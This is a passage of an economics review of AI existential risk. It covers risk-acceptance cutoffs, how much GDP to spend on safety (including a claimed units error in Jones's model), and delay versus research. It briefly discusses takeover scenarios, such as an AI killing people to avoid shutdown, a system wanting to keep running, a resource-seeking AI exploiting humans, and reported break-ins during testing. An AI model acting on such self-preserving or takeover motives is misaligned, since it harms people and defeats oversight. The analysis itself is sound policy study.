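If all four probabilities are 50%, the total is about 19%. In this scheme, people are safe from AI if there is no takeover, but they also miss the explosive growth, because slow human decisions hold the economy back.

Growiec and Prettner describe several ways a takeover could end badly. The AI's goals might give no weight to people. It might maximise a version of human consumption that leaves out something essential, such as oxygen, or one that includes something lethal, such as a new drug. Rapid growth might have side effects that build up until they kill everyone. Or the AI might stop working after people had come to depend on it for survival.

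In their central case, θ is 1.5, people discount the future at 3% a year, and a takeover raises growth from 1.75% to 30% a year. They ask what a planner acting for everyone would choose:

- If the danger comes once, at takeover, the planner accepts a risk of at most 0.28%.
- If extinction is certain to follow eventually, the planner wants the AI only if extinction comes at least 196 years after takeover.
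- If the hazard rate rises with consumption but levels off, it must level off below about 0.009% a year.
- If the hazard rate keeps rising with the logarithm of consumption, the planner never wants the AI.

The cutoff for a one-time danger is 45% when θ is 1, but only about 0.001% when θ is 2. θ therefore seems to matter even more here than in Jones's paper, but much of the gap between the two papers comes from how they value a year of life. Growiec and Prettner treat life at bare subsistence as no better than death, and their results correspond to a person who now consumes about 47,000 times the subsistence amount. At θ = 1.5, this makes a year of life worth about 430 years' consumption, compared with six in Jones's paper. For an American with 40 years left to live, it implies a VSL of nearly $700 million, about fifty times the figure US agencies use.

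If a year of life is worth six years' consumption and everything else stays the same, the cutoff rises from 0.28% to about 16% at θ = 1.5, and from 0.001% to about 8% at θ = 2. Growiec and Prettner report that the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have mentioned probabilities of doom of about 10% to 25%. All of these exceed a cutoff of 0.28%, but some are below 16%. The 0.28% figure is therefore weak support for the claim that people would refuse the technology unless it were almost perfectly safe, though the 16% figure relies on applying a price for small risks to the death of everyone.

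Both papers favour θ above 1. Most estimates based on people's economic behaviour are above 1, and Jones finds it unappealing that θ of 1 or less would justify any risk short of certain extinction in return for infinite consumption. But these estimates don't come from choices about extinction, and Growiec and Prettner warn that the same θ may not describe both how people spread consumption over time and how much existential risk they would accept.

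Thompson (2026), in *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, objects that this literature assumes an AI with the wrong goals will harm people. Thompson argues that a patient AI that wanted resources might leave people alive and productive, because it could take more from them over time. If so, extinction is less likely than Growiec and Prettner's scheme implies, but the cutoff does not change. People might also survive in poor conditions, which would make the gamble less attractive than one whose only outcomes are riches and death.

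### Who gains, and who agreed?

A cutoff based on the average person's gain can be too high for people who gain little. Suppose AI raises consumption a hundredfold for half the population and does nothing for the other half. Average consumption rises about fiftyfold, and someone with θ = 2 who received that average gain would accept a risk of up to 14%. The half who gain nothing should accept no risk. A planner who adds up everyone's wellbeing would accept up to about 7.6%.

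Redistribution could solve much of this problem. At θ = 2, a person whose consumption has risen a hundredfold could give away half of it and lose almost no wellbeing. But 14% is the right cutoff only if the rich actually share, which EPA's benefit-cost test doesn't require.

People also differ in how much they have to lose. In the illustration with θ = 2, someone who consumes half the US average would accept a risk of about 26% for a tenfold rise, while someone who consumes five times the average would accept only 2.6%. In *At what point do we decide AI's risks outweigh its promise?*, a 2024 article from the Stanford research institute SIEPR, Jones suggests that poorer countries may therefore be more willing to gamble, and notes that the entrepreneurs who design AI may tolerate more risk than the average person. Growiec and Prettner expect a few political and company leaders to make the decision,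 and think those leaders' public conduct suggests exceptionally low aversion to existential risk.

This is harder to defend than an unequal share of the gains, because nobody can opt out. A worker can turn down a dangerous job and take a safer one for less pay, but a person who would accept at most a 2% risk of extinction cannot avoid a 10% risk a developer takes. The patient in Bostrom's surgery analogy would normally have to consent to the operation.

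The best reply is that a decision not to build AI also affects people who never agreed to it, including patients who might have lived. If every person had a veto, society could neither go ahead nor refuse. That is a good argument against requiring unanimous consent, but it doesn't give developers the right to decide for everyone. Developers may also accept more risk than the cost-benefit models justify. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, finds that risks of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity, and that selfish actors should be willing to accept even higher risks.

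### Could the benefits come later?

A cutoff based only on choosing between AI now and never having AI leaves out the option of waiting. A person with θ = 2 would accept a 20% risk of extinction for tenfold consumption and a life twice as long. But if waiting a year halved the risk, they would do better to wait, unless they were likely to die within the year. Jones acknowledges this and says his calculations apply once delay can no longer reduce the risk.

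An extension of his model, *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’: An Extension for EAs*, calculates how long a pause should last. In August 2025 its author corrected an error in the code, and the corrected results show that some pause is best in certain cases.

If AI is delayed, some people will die before its benefits arrive, which is why Bostrom's concern for existing people favours speed. But he finds that the best strategy is often to move quickly until the AI is capable enough and then pause briefly before full deployment, according to the abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Optimal timing for superintelligence* (2026). A developer could therefore have good reason to delay deployment even when the risk is well below the cutoff.

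## How much should a society spend to reduce the risk?

A cutoff can help a society decide whether to build a dangerous AI, but developers are already building one. In his 2025 paper on existential risk, Jones therefore assumes that the AI is coming and asks what share of its income a society should spend to make extinction less likely. In his main example, he finds that it should spend 15.8% of gross domestic product (GDP, the value of everything a country produces in a year) every year for ten years. That figure appears to result from a units error. After correcting the error, the case for spending depends much more on how large the risk is.

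### The Covid comparison

Covid-19 killed 1.3 million people in the United States, and Jones puts its mortality rate at around 0.3%. People stayed home to avoid it, and the country lost nearly 4% of GDP, which Jones treats as what Americans gave up to lower their risk of death. Many experts think the risk from advanced AI is at least 0.3%, so giving up a similar share of GDP to reduce it might be reasonable.

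Jones is cautious about this comparison because the pandemic was short and nobody knows whether 4% was the right amount. In 2020, he and two colleagues, Robert Hall and Peter Klenow, estimated that Americans would have given up 28% of GDP to avoid the pandemic, assuming a mortality rate of 0.44%. How long the spending lasts also matters. If 4% of one year's GDP is a fair price for avoiding a 0.3% risk, then avoiding a 1% risk is worth about 13% of one year's GDP, or 1.3% a year for a decade.

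Covid mostly killed old people, who had fewer years to lose than the average victim of an extinction would, so the comparison may understate what people would pay. But Chevalier (2025), in *Existential AI risk*, a published comment on Jones's paper, points out that people who stayed home mainly protected themselves, and that a government buying vaccines can give them to its own citizens first. A country that makes AI safer also protects other countries, and it may be less willing to pay for their protection.

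### From the marginal rule to a share of income

In Jones's model, a person with income y spends x on reducing the risk and consumes the rest, c = y − x. The disaster can happen only once, at the end of a period of perhaps ten years. The person chooses x to maximise

u(c) + (1 − δ(x))βV,

which is the wellbeing from consumption now plus the chance of surviving times the value of life afterwards. The best choice satisfies the marginal rule from the first section, u′(c) = −δ′(x)βV. Multiplying both sides by x and dividing by u′(c)c gives

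s/(1 − s) = η · δ(x) · βV/(u′(c)c),

where s is the share of income that goes to safety and η = −δ′(x)x/δ(x).

The right side is the product of three factors. The first is the effectiveness of spending, η, which is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. The second is the risk itself. The third is the value of the person's remaining life in years of consumption, which is about 180 for a VSL of $10 million and average US consumption of $56,000 a year.

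Jones suggests that η is at least 0.01 and takes the risk to be 1%. The product is then

0.01 × 1% × 180 = 1.8%,

so it could be best to spend about 1.8% of GDP. An effectiveness of 0.01 is very low, since doubling the budget would lower a 1% risk only to about 0.993%. The answer is still large because people value their lives at so many years of consumption. But Jones has no data behind the 0.01, and it is hard to see how anyone could measure it.

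### How Jones gets 15.8%

Effectiveness also changes as spending grows, so Jones needs a formula for the whole curve:

δ(x) = (1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀e^(−αNx).

Here δ₀ is the risk if nobody spends, φ is the share of the risk that spending can remove, N is the number of people who each spend x, and α is how effectively their spending reduces risk. This is the chemical plant's curve, except that the risk never falls below (1 − φ)δ₀, however much people spend.

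To choose α, Jones asks what share ξ of the removable risk would disappear if society spent a year's GDP on the problem. If the disaster is T years away, then αN = −T ln(1 − ξ).

In the main example, δ₀ is 1%, φ and ξ are both one half, T is ten years and θ is 2. Spending a year's GDP would therefore lower the risk from 1% to 0.75%, and spending a second year's GDP would lower it to 0.625%. A 40-year-old with 40 years to live would have 30 left when the danger arrived, so Jones reduces the value of a life from $10 million to $7.5 million. After discounting at about 1% a year, this is worth roughly 120 years of consumption. The best level of spending solves

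e^(αNx) = αNφδ₀ · βV/u′(c),

and comes to 15.8% of GDP a year. It removes two-thirds of the removable risk. Jones then changes one input at a time:

| Change from the main example | Best spending (% of GDP a year) | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15.8 | 0.67% |
| Initial risk is 0.5% | 8.3 | 0.39% |
| Initial risk is 2% | 23.2 | 1.20% |
| Money can remove only a fifth of the risk | 5.9 | 0.93% |
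| A year's GDP removes 20% of the removable risk | 7.2 | 0.93% |
| A year's GDP removes 80% of the removable risk | 12.5 | 0.57% |
| VSL is $5 million | 8.3 | 0.78% |
| Disaster is 20 years away | 10.2 | 0.62% |
| People care about one future generation | 29.5 | 0.56% |

As with the plant, spending is highest when it is moderately effective. The last row assumes a future generation as large as the present one. Jones values each future life at twice the life of an average living American, because that American is already about 40.

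### When the best budget is zero

The first dollar may not be worth spending at all. Let W be the most people would pay to remove all of the removable risk, as a share of one year's GDP. In the main example, W is half of 1% times 120 years, or 0.6. Jones finds that society should spend nothing if, approximately,

ξ · T · W < 1.

The left side is 0.5 × 10 × 0.6 = 3, so spending is worthwhile. If money worked only a fifth as well, or could remove only a fifth as much of the risk, the left side would fall to 0.6 and the best budget would be zero. The best budget would also be zero if the initial risk were 0.1%.

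Because nobody knows the inputs, Jones also ran 10 million simulations with random values. He drew the initial risk from 0% to 2%, the removable share from 0% to 100%, the effectiveness ξ from 0% to 99%, the VSL from $5 million to $15 million, and the time to the disaster from 5 to 20 years. Within each range, every value was equally likely. The best level of spending averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was zero in 33.1% of the runs and at least 1% in 65.1%.

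The 8.1% average is separate from the 15.8% result, which comes from setting each input near the middle of its range. The paper's conclusion can confuse readers because it describes the inputs of the main example and then gives the answer as "more than 8%".

Fewer than 2% of the runs fall between zero and 1% of GDP, so optimal spending is usually either huge or zero. The 65.1% isn't the probability that spending is justified, because Jones assumed the ranges from which the parameters are drawn. Someone who doubted that safety research works would draw ξ from a lower range and find that optimal spending is zero in many more runs. None of the runs allows for the possibility that spending makes the danger worse.

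The risks Jones assumes are lower than many experts' estimates. In a survey he cites of more than 2,500 AI researchers, the median estimate of existential risk was 5% or 10%, depending on the question. When he let the risk range up to 10%, the average best share rose to 20.7%, and the fraction of runs where the best share was zero fell to 12.8%. But a cautious assumption about risk doesn't justify an optimistic one about effectiveness. A society also can't set its budget by averaging the best ones, because it has to choose one budget before it knows which run's assumptions are true.

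### A mistake in the units

Spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years costs 1.58 years' GDP. Jones calculates that people would pay at most 0.6 of a year's GDP to remove all of the removable risk, and the programme removes only two-thirds of it, so they would be paying about four times what the extra safety is worth to them. With GDP at $86,000 per person, the programme costs about $136,000 each for a cut in risk of a third of a percentage point. That is about $41 million for each American life saved, whereas the model assumes a VSL of $10 million.

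The likely cause is that the equation counts the benefits of ten years' spending but the cost of only one. The factor T inside αN makes each percentage point of GDP reduce the risk for ten years running. Nothing on the cost side reflects that people also give up the money ten times. If the cost counts in every year, the equation becomes

e^(αNx) = (αN/T)φδ₀ · βV/u′(c),

and the condition for spending nothing is roughly ξW < 1. In the main example ξW is 0.3, or about 0.4 without the approximation, so the best budget is zero. It is also zero in every other row of the table except the last, where concern for a future generation justifies about 5% of GDP a year.

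Only about 15% of the simulation runs would then justify any spending, compared with the 67% Jones reports. If the risk can be as high as 10%, about half would.

Even after the correction, spending is worthwhile if the risk exceeds about 2.4%, with the other inputs unchanged. Dividing the benefit by ten has the same effect as dividing the risk by ten, so Jones's results still hold for risks ten times as large. Society should spend 8.3% of GDP a year if the risk is 5%, and 15.8% if it is 10%. These risks are the median estimates in the survey he cites, although not all the researchers were estimating the risk over the next ten years.

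Jones has kept his headline figures. His August 2025 slides repeat the March working paper's results, and the abstract of the published chapter, *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025), still says that most scenarios justify spending at least 1% of GDP a year. The main change is that the experts' risk estimates now cover the next "decade or two" instead of the next decade. In January 2026 he gave Gilson (2026) the same average of about 8%.

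In his slides, Jones says that spending $100 billion a year, a third of 1% of GDP, is easy to justify. Over ten years that is $1 trillion, which would have to lower the risk by about 0.04 percentage points to be worth the cost to Americans. At the effectiveness assumed in his main example, it would lower the risk by only about 0.01 points. The first trillion might well do more, since researchers can start with the most promising work, but his formula doesn't account for this.

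### A cheaper programme

In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley argue for more spending without relying on Jones's model. They start with a list of measures the US government could fund, including vaccines for the virus families most likely to cause pandemics, wastewater monitoring for new germs, steps to prevent nuclear war, and research on AI safety. These would cost about $320 billion over a decade, which they round up to $400 billion.

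They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people. Using the philosopher Toby Ord's estimates, they calculate a combined risk of about 1.85% that AI, engineered pandemics or nuclear war will cause one over the next decade. The average American's risk of dying in such a catastrophe is about 1%, roughly ten times the risk of dying in a car accident.

They assume that the whole list would lower the risk of catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points. Since a catastrophe would kill at least five of every nine people, each American's risk of death falls by at least 0.055 points. Across 330 million people, that saves 181,500 lives on average. At a deliberately low VSL of $7 million, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion, or $646 billion after ten years of discounting at 7%. The benefit exceeds the $400 billion cost even without counting foreigners' lives. About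 80% of the benefit, or $517 billion, goes to Americans who are already alive.

The weak point is the assumption that the measures would reduce the risk by 0.1 percentage points. Shulman and Thornley defend it by asking the reader to imagine many worlds that fit the evidence about our own, and to accept that the measures would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand of them. Much like Jones's 0.01, this figure is a judgment about effectiveness that isn't based on measurement. Shulman and Thornley consider it cautious and think 0.5 points is more likely.

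Their programme needs to remove more than twenty times as much risk per dollar as the spending in Jones's main example. This is more plausible for a small programme than a large one, and much of the money would go to pandemic defences that engineers already know how to build and that would also help with ordinary pandemics. AI safety would get at most $10 billion over the decade, a hundredth of what it would get under Jones's $100 billion a year. The paper is good support for spending more on AI safety than governments do now, but not for several percent of GDP.

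Shulman and Thornley deliberately leave out future generations. If preventing people from ever existing is an overwhelming loss, even a tiny cut in the risk justifies almost any sacrifice today, and voters would reject a government that acted on that reasoning. Shulman and Thornley would count only what citizens choose to pay for the future. If each American paid $5 a year, that would raise $1.65 billion a year, enough to build large refuges where some people could survive a catastrophe.

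There is also a philosophical reason to be careful about the last row of Jones's table. He assumes that people who survive the AI danger are safe from then on. *High risk, low reward* argues that if humanity faces high risks in general, preventing one catastrophe is worth much less, because another may soon follow. This matters little for people now alive, since a later hazard rate of 1% a year would shorten 30 remaining years to about 26. But at that rate humanity would last only another century on average, which matters far more if the case for spending rests on many future generations.

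### Other uses of the money

A programme can be worth more than it costs and still be a worse use of money than the alternatives. Shulman and Thornley's list costs about $2.2 million for each American life saved, well below the official VSL. If it prevents catastrophes everywhere, it saves at least 5 million lives on average, at about $80,000 each. Some charities that fight malaria and other diseases in poor countries save a life for roughly $5,000. Someone who wanted to save the most lives with the next dollar would give it to one of those charities, unless they also counted future people or the list were much more effective than its supporters assume.

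One reply is that the money wouldn't otherwise go to malaria. In Jones's model, it comes from ordinary consumption, and the US government already pays millions of dollars per life saved for safer roads and cleaner air. Cheap ways to save lives also run out, so charities could not keep saving people at $5,000 each if they received hundreds of billions of dollars. Both points are fair, but they show only that AI safety compares well with what governments and consumers actually buy, not that it is the best use of the money.

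The same comparison applies within catastrophe prevention, where wastewater monitoring might prevent more deaths per dollar than AI research. Jones's formula gives a budget for one risk and accounts for other existential risks only by slightly lowering the value of surviving. A government that applied it separately to AI, pandemics and nuclear war would also overlook that each programme makes taxpayers poorer, and so less willing to pay for the next.

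### Who pays and who benefits

Jones's model has one representative person, who pays for all the safety and gets all the benefit. In practice, governments pay, and each has a reason to let the others do it. Shulman and Thornley's list of protective measures costs $400 billion and is worth $646 billion to the United States. A country with the same value of a statistical life and a fiftieth of the population would get about $13 billion from it. That country wouldn't pay $400 billion alone, but it would get the same benefit if the United States paid.

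Chevalier uses asteroid defence to see what governments will pay for protection that everyone shares. The United States spent less than $2 billion on it from 2015 to 2024, and she generously puts the total cost at $3 billion. She guesses that this halved the risk of an asteroid destroying the country, reducing the risk over ten years by about 1.2 in 100,000. In a population of 340 million, that is about 4,000 expected lives saved, at about $0.75 million each, a tenth of the $7.5 million in Jones's model. Europe and the United States account for almost all of the world's spending on asteroid defence.

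As with Starr's accident records, the budget shows what a government did, which may not be what its citizens wanted. In a 2023 Pew survey, 60% of American adults said asteroid defence should be NASA's highest priority. Chevalier suggests that voters may find it hard to judge small probabilities, or may regard extinction as less bad than the sum of the individual deaths. She finds it hard to dispute Jones's main conclusion that society should invest significantly more, but doubts that governments will do so without a new way to share the cost.

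Sharing costs among countries would also make more projects worth funding. Shulman and Thornley give the example of a $1 trillion measure that lowers the risk of catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points. It costs more than the $646 billion the United States would gain, but a group of countries could split the cost so that each gains more than it pays. Such a deal is harder to reach for AI than for asteroids, because countries can profit from AI but not from an asteroid. Chevalier warns that if one country limits its AI development, others could respond by taking more risks with theirs.

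### What would the money buy?

At current GDP, 15.8% is about $4.9 trillion a year. Lashkari's *Discussion of “How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?”* puts all AI investment at about 1% of US GDP and US spending on climate change at between 0.6% and 1.2%. Even $100 billion a year would pay for 100,000 researchers at $1 million each, including their computers. Few people have the skills for this work, and training more takes years. A sudden increase in funding could attract people with weak ideas or pay for research that mainly makes AI more capable.

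Shulman and Thornley argue that returns also diminish because safety measures make each other less useful. Suppose there is a 10% chance that an engineered germ spreads and, if it does, a 10% chance that it destroys civilisation, for a total risk of 1%. Halving the first chance with safer laboratories removes 0.5 percentage points of risk. But if wastewater monitoring has already halved the second chance, the safer laboratories remove only 0.25 points. Jones's curve has the same property, since each extra year's GDP halves the remaining risk.

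People also disagree about what would help. In *What would actually reduce AI risk*, Todd notes that some want an indefinite international pause, while others want the United States to speed up and beat China. Some want a single national project, and others want to make every model public. If one side is right, money spent on the other side's plan could increase the danger. Todd prefers measures that look useful, or at least harmless, from many points of view. That probably leaves fewer ways to spend trillions of dollars.

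Spending can also take the form of forgone income, not just research grants. The 4% of GDP in the Covid comparison was output that people gave up by staying at home. A society could likewise give up some of the income it would get from faster AI development, which would require no extra researchers. Lashkari points out that most proposals for reducing the risk would also affect how fast AI develops, so Jones's separation between building AI and paying to make it safe may not hold.

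### Doubts about the danger itself

The economist Joshua Gans attended the conference where Jones presented the paper and came away less worried than many of the people there. In *i think we will be ok*, he says the only known way to deal with the risk from superintelligent AI is to slow its development dramatically, which people won't do because AI is too valuable. But its value also makes him optimistic. He argues that in the usual story the AI kills everyone to avoid being shut down, but people have no reason to shut down something so valuable, so the AI has no reason to kill them. He thinks the danger would arise only if the AI stopped being useful.

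Even when AI in general is valuable, owners can still replace or hold back a particular system. Companies replace profitable models when better ones arrive, and developers held back valuable models in 2026 because of safety concerns. A system that wanted to keep running could therefore still see people as a threat. Growiec and Prettner's scenarios also show that a catastrophe doesn't require an AI that fears being shut down.

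Gans's argument also gives no reason to expect less danger from people who use AI to do harm, such as by designing a deadly virus. Jones includes this danger in the risk he analyzes, and Gans thinks it deserves more attention.

Jones tells Gilson that even a 1% risk of disaster justifies steps that are "economically large and meaningful". But with the units corrected, a 1% risk justifies no spending in his main example, while a 5% risk justifies spending 8.3% of GDP a year. So if Gans persuades someone to lower their estimate from 5% to 1%, that person should also change their mind about the budget, unless they think the money would work much better than Jones assumes.

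## Is safety better bought with research or with delay?

A developer can make a dangerous technology safer by funding research or by delaying it. Delay postpones the technology's benefits, a loss that appears in nobody's budget, but it gives people time to find out how dangerous the technology is and what to do about it.

The marginal rule covers time as well as money. Suppose an AI would kill everyone with a probability of 20% if society deployed it today, and each year of waiting removes about 39% of the remaining risk. After d years, the risk is

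p(d) = 20% · e^(−0.5d).

Suppose also that the benefits are so large that a year of ordinary life beforehand hardly counts in the comparison. At a discount rate of 3%, society should wait as long as

−p′(d) > 3% · (1 − p(d)).

The left side is how fast waiting lowers the risk. The right side is the yearly loss from getting the benefits later, allowing for the chance that nobody survives to enjoy them. At the start, waiting lowers the risk by 10 percentage points a year, and the loss from delay is equivalent to 2.4 points a year. The two sides are equal after about two and a half years, when the risk is 5.7%.

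The answer depends on how much people learn while they wait. If a year of waiting removed only about a tenth of the remaining risk, it would be best not to wait at all, because the losses from even the first year of delay would outweigh the benefits.

### Does waiting teach people anything?

In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) model an economy in which every industry can switch to a new technology that improves faster than the old one. The technology may turn out to have many harmful uses, which they call a disaster. If that happens, some of the industries that have switched cannot switch back, and the damage they do grows with the power of the technology. Nobody knows whether a disaster is coming, but each year without one makes it seem less likely.

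In their numerical example, people start out believing that a disaster is 20% likely, and one that is coming takes 20 years to arrive on average. After t quiet years, the odds of a disaster are

0.25 · e^(−0.05t),

so the probability falls to 8.4% after 20 years and 3.3% after 40. An industry should switch once

gain this year > μ · 5% · 50% · loss if stuck.

Here μ is the current probability that a disaster is coming, 5% is the yearly rate at which it would arrive, and 50% is the chance that the industry could not switch back. The loss if stuck is the present value of the damage and the lost output. The right side shrinks as years pass without a disaster, so industries switch in order of how much damage they could do, starting with the least dangerous.

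If the old technology improves by 2% a year and the new one by 2.6%, the last industry should switch after about 40 years. If the new one improves by 3.8% a year, the last industry should switch after almost 60 years. The model's formula implies that the first industry should switch sooner when the technology improves faster, after roughly nine years instead of eighteen. But the possible damage also grows faster, so the most dangerous industries should wait longer. Waiting also means giving up less, since more of the benefits lie in the distant future. Adoption starts slowly partly because the new technology is assumed to be no better than the old one at first, so waiting in the early years gives up almost nothing.

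Joshua Gans (2025) comes close to the opposite conclusion in *How learning about harms impacts the optimal rate of artificial intelligence adoption*. If regulators learn about harms from real-world use, faster adoption reveals the harms sooner, so society can react sooner. The case for speed is even stronger if people can stop using AI once they discover a harm. *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, a summary in Economic Policy, the journal that published the paper, concludes that there is no reason to delay when harms appear only in real use.

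The two papers disagree because Acemoglu and Lensman's model assumes that evidence arrives at the same rate whether every industry uses the technology or none does. If evidence came only from use, a society that waited 40 years would still put the chance of disaster at 20%, and it would have given up 40 years of benefits without learning anything. Acemoglu and Lensman defend the assumption by arguing that people can recognise many misuses without widespread adoption. They concede that people might learn something from early adoption, which could justify experiments in a few industries.

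Which assumption fits AI depends on the harm. Anthropic found its three break-ins of 2026 by reviewing its own test runs, so developers can discover some dangers without releasing anything. Harm to schoolchildren's learning would probably appear only after many schools had adopted AI, and Acemoglu and Lensman suspect that schools might then be unable to give it up. In that case, using AI would be the best way to discover the harm, but would also make it permanent. Gans's argument is strongest for harms that are small, visible and reversible, and weakest for extinction.

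A limited trial could provide much of the information with much less exposure. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) proposes that a regulator first decide whether a developer may release a system at once or must experiment with it under restrictions. If the developer must experiment, the regulator would use the results to decide whether to approve the system for the public or withdraw it.

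### A speed limit that changes with the evidence

In the preprint *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) assume that knowledge grows both as time passes and as a company scales a technology up, and that the company cannot reverse the scaling. They recommend an adaptive speed limit, which caps how far the company may scale up in each period and changes as evidence comes in. The regulator sets the cap to match the path it would choose if it controlled the technology itself, and the company may go more slowly.

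The speed limit guarantees that society does at least as well, on average, as it would with the regulator in control, whatever the company privately knows. In Koh and Sanguanmoo's model, the company knows at least as much as the regulator and is keener to expand than society is, because it captures more of the gains or bears less of the harm. If such a company stays below the limit, it must have learned something bad enough to outweigh its keenness to expand, so society benefits from its caution. They also prove that, among policies with this guarantee, the speed limit is the only one a regulator would always want to keep following later.

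The proof doesn't determine how high the limit should be. To set it, the regulator needs a starting probability that the technology is dangerous and a value for the harm it might do. Koh and Sanguanmoo think that the 2023 open letter calling for a pause in large AI experiments now looks premature, because more powerful systems have not caused significant harm and people have learned a great deal from continued scaling. They wrote this before developers disclosed the break-ins of 2026.

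Their main results are about learning how dangerous a technology is. In an extension, waiting also gives safety researchers and governments time to make it less dangerous, which adds to the value of going slowly.

### When standing still is dangerous

Pausing AI development to do safety research does not always keep people safe in the meantime. The economists Trammell and Aschenbrenner distinguish state risk, which accrues for as long as a dangerous capability exists, from step risk (which they call transition risk), which arises each time the capability advances. An AI model that criminals can use to design a virus creates state risk every day it is available. Training a stronger model whose behaviour nobody can predict creates step risk.

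Suppose humanity has to pass through a dangerous stage to reach a safer one. The hazard rate during the stage is h per year, the stage lasts T years, and the advance itself adds a fixed amount k. The probability of disaster is

1 − e^(−(hT + k)).

If the state risk h is 1% a year and the step risk k is 5%, a stage that lasts 20 years carries a total risk of 22%. If faster progress shortens the stage to 10 years, the total falls to 14%, because people face the same step risk but are exposed to the state risk for half as long. This is how Trammell and Aschenbrenner conclude that faster technological development may lower total risk when standing still is dangerous.

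The argument holds only if progress eventually leads to a safer stage. If the next stage has a hazard rate of 3% a year and nothing better follows, getting there sooner makes matters worse. k must also stay the same at higher speed. A company that rushes may skip tests, which makes each advance more dangerous.

State risk also limits what a pause can do about systems that already exist. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models rival developers. In its model, an AI whose abilities have outrun safety research continues to create risk during a pause, until the research catches up. A pause is therefore safest before developers have built anything they don't know how to control.

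### What delay costs people who are alive now

Bostrom often favours moving quickly and pausing only briefly before full deployment, because people now alive may die waiting for the benefits. Suppose, in the 20% example, that AI would let survivors live enormously longer, and replace the 3% discount rate with a person's yearly chance of death. Someone with a 1% chance of dying each year should then want society to wait about four and a half years, while someone with a 10% chance should want to wait only about four months. If AI would make people richer without making them live longer, this reason for haste no longer applies.

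People who have not been born yet would lose little from a delay of a few years, but they would never live if humanity went extinct. Bostrom doesn't count them in his calculation, and doing so would lengthen the best delay. But a pause of any length is useful only if somebody makes progress on safety during it. The speed of that progress depends on how many people and computers work on the problem, so the best length of a delay depends on the amount of research.

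### Research and delay in one model

Li Gan's *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) puts research and delay into one model. In the model, an AI company at "full speed" uses 50% of its computing power, or compute, for capability research, which makes models stronger, 5% for safety research, and 45% for serving customers. The model covers a takeoff period, from the first AI that can automate machine learning engineering to one that outperforms the best human experts in every field.

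Capability F rises from 0 to 1 over the takeoff. Its rate of growth depends on how good the current model is at research and how much compute the research gets:

dF/dt = φ(F) · √(xK).

K is the company's total compute, which doubles every six months, and x is the share that goes to capability research. The factor φ(F) rises tenfold over the takeoff because stronger models do research faster. Progress is proportional to the square root of x, so halving x slows progress to about 71% of its previous rate.

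Safety knowledge S accumulates each month at the rate

dS/dt = 0.086 · (½ + ½√(s/5%)),

where s is the share of compute that goes to safety research. Half of the learning at full speed needs no dedicated compute, because the company also learns by studying models it has already deployed.

The hazard rate, here the monthly risk of losing control of AI for good, is

λ = [h(F) + k(F) · dF/dt] · e^(−S).

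The first term in the brackets is state risk and the second is step risk. Safety knowledge reduces both in the same proportion. A year of research at the 5% share adds 1.03 to S, which cuts the hazard rate at every later stage to about 36% of what it would have been. Adding up the hazard over the whole takeoff gives H, and the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H).

Gan assumes that at full speed, the takeoff lasts 18 months and the probability of catastrophe is 75%. He takes both numbers from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development and has proposed limits on its pace. The same example supposes that regulation requiring companies to prove their systems safe would cut the risk to 40%. Gan treats this reduction as the effect of a 12-month pause at the start of the takeoff and uses it to work out how productive safety research must be. He also reports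 results for a full-speed risk of 25%.

If the safety share stays constant, safety knowledge equals the rate of learning multiplied by the time elapsed, so a company can gain more of it through either research or delay. Raising the safety share from 5% to 20% makes learning one and a half times as fast, so the company knows as much after 18 months as it otherwise would after 27. Waiting the extra nine months instead would expose people to nine more months of state risk.

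### Who should give up the compute?

Extra compute for safety research can come from the compute that serves customers or from capability research. Customers might accept slower answers or stricter usage limits, in which case safety research would increase without delaying capability progress. Taking the compute from capability research increases safety research and also slows capability progress. If the company halves capability research and gives the freed compute to safety, it learns about safety about 1.7 times as fast, and the takeoff lasts 22.1 months instead of 18. By the end, the company has about twice as much safety knowledge as it would have had at full speed.

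Gan asks which source of compute for safety removes more hazard for the same loss of services to customers, including the better models they have to wait for. Moving a percentage point of compute to safety removes about 25% more hazard when the compute comes from capability research, because this delays the end of the takeoff by 0.11 months and gives safety knowledge longer to build up.

The loss from that delay depends on how much of the compute freed from capability research after the takeoff can serve customers. If all of it can, customers' share of compute rises to 95%. The loss from finishing late is then large, and it is better to take compute from customers. If none of it can, their share stays at 45%, and some compute should come from capability research too. The break-even share in Gan's main case is 63.5%. Anthropic has warned investors that it could be left with leased or dedicated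 equipment poorly suited to its needs, so it is not safe to assume that all of the freed compute could serve customers.

The break-even share also depends on how companies use their compute now. When capability research already takes a large share, cutting it by one percentage point causes less delay. Above a research share of about 64%, capability research is the cheaper source of compute even if customers could use all the compute freed by cutting it. According to Anthropic's accounts, at least 73% of its compute spending in the first half of 2026 went to uses other than serving paying customers, although that figure includes free users and internal use. Other estimates put OpenAI's research share at about half in 2025. Under the model, the better choice can therefore differ between two companies in the same industry.

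The advice also depends on how quickly the value of extra service to customers diminishes. Gan assumes the value rises with the square root of the amount of service. If returns diminish faster than that, capability research should give up compute in every case he tests, and if they diminish more slowly, customers should. He describes this assumption as a choice about how to value services rather than an estimate.

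### How much the research buys

In Gan's main comparison, customers give up 11.5% of the services they would have received during the takeoff, or about two months' worth. If the company raises the safety share to 14.8% and keeps it there, the probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to 58%. If it does most of the safety work early instead, the probability falls to 51%. When the full-speed risk is 25%, doing most of the work early cuts it to 14%. At either starting risk, the early schedule removes a little under half of the total hazard.

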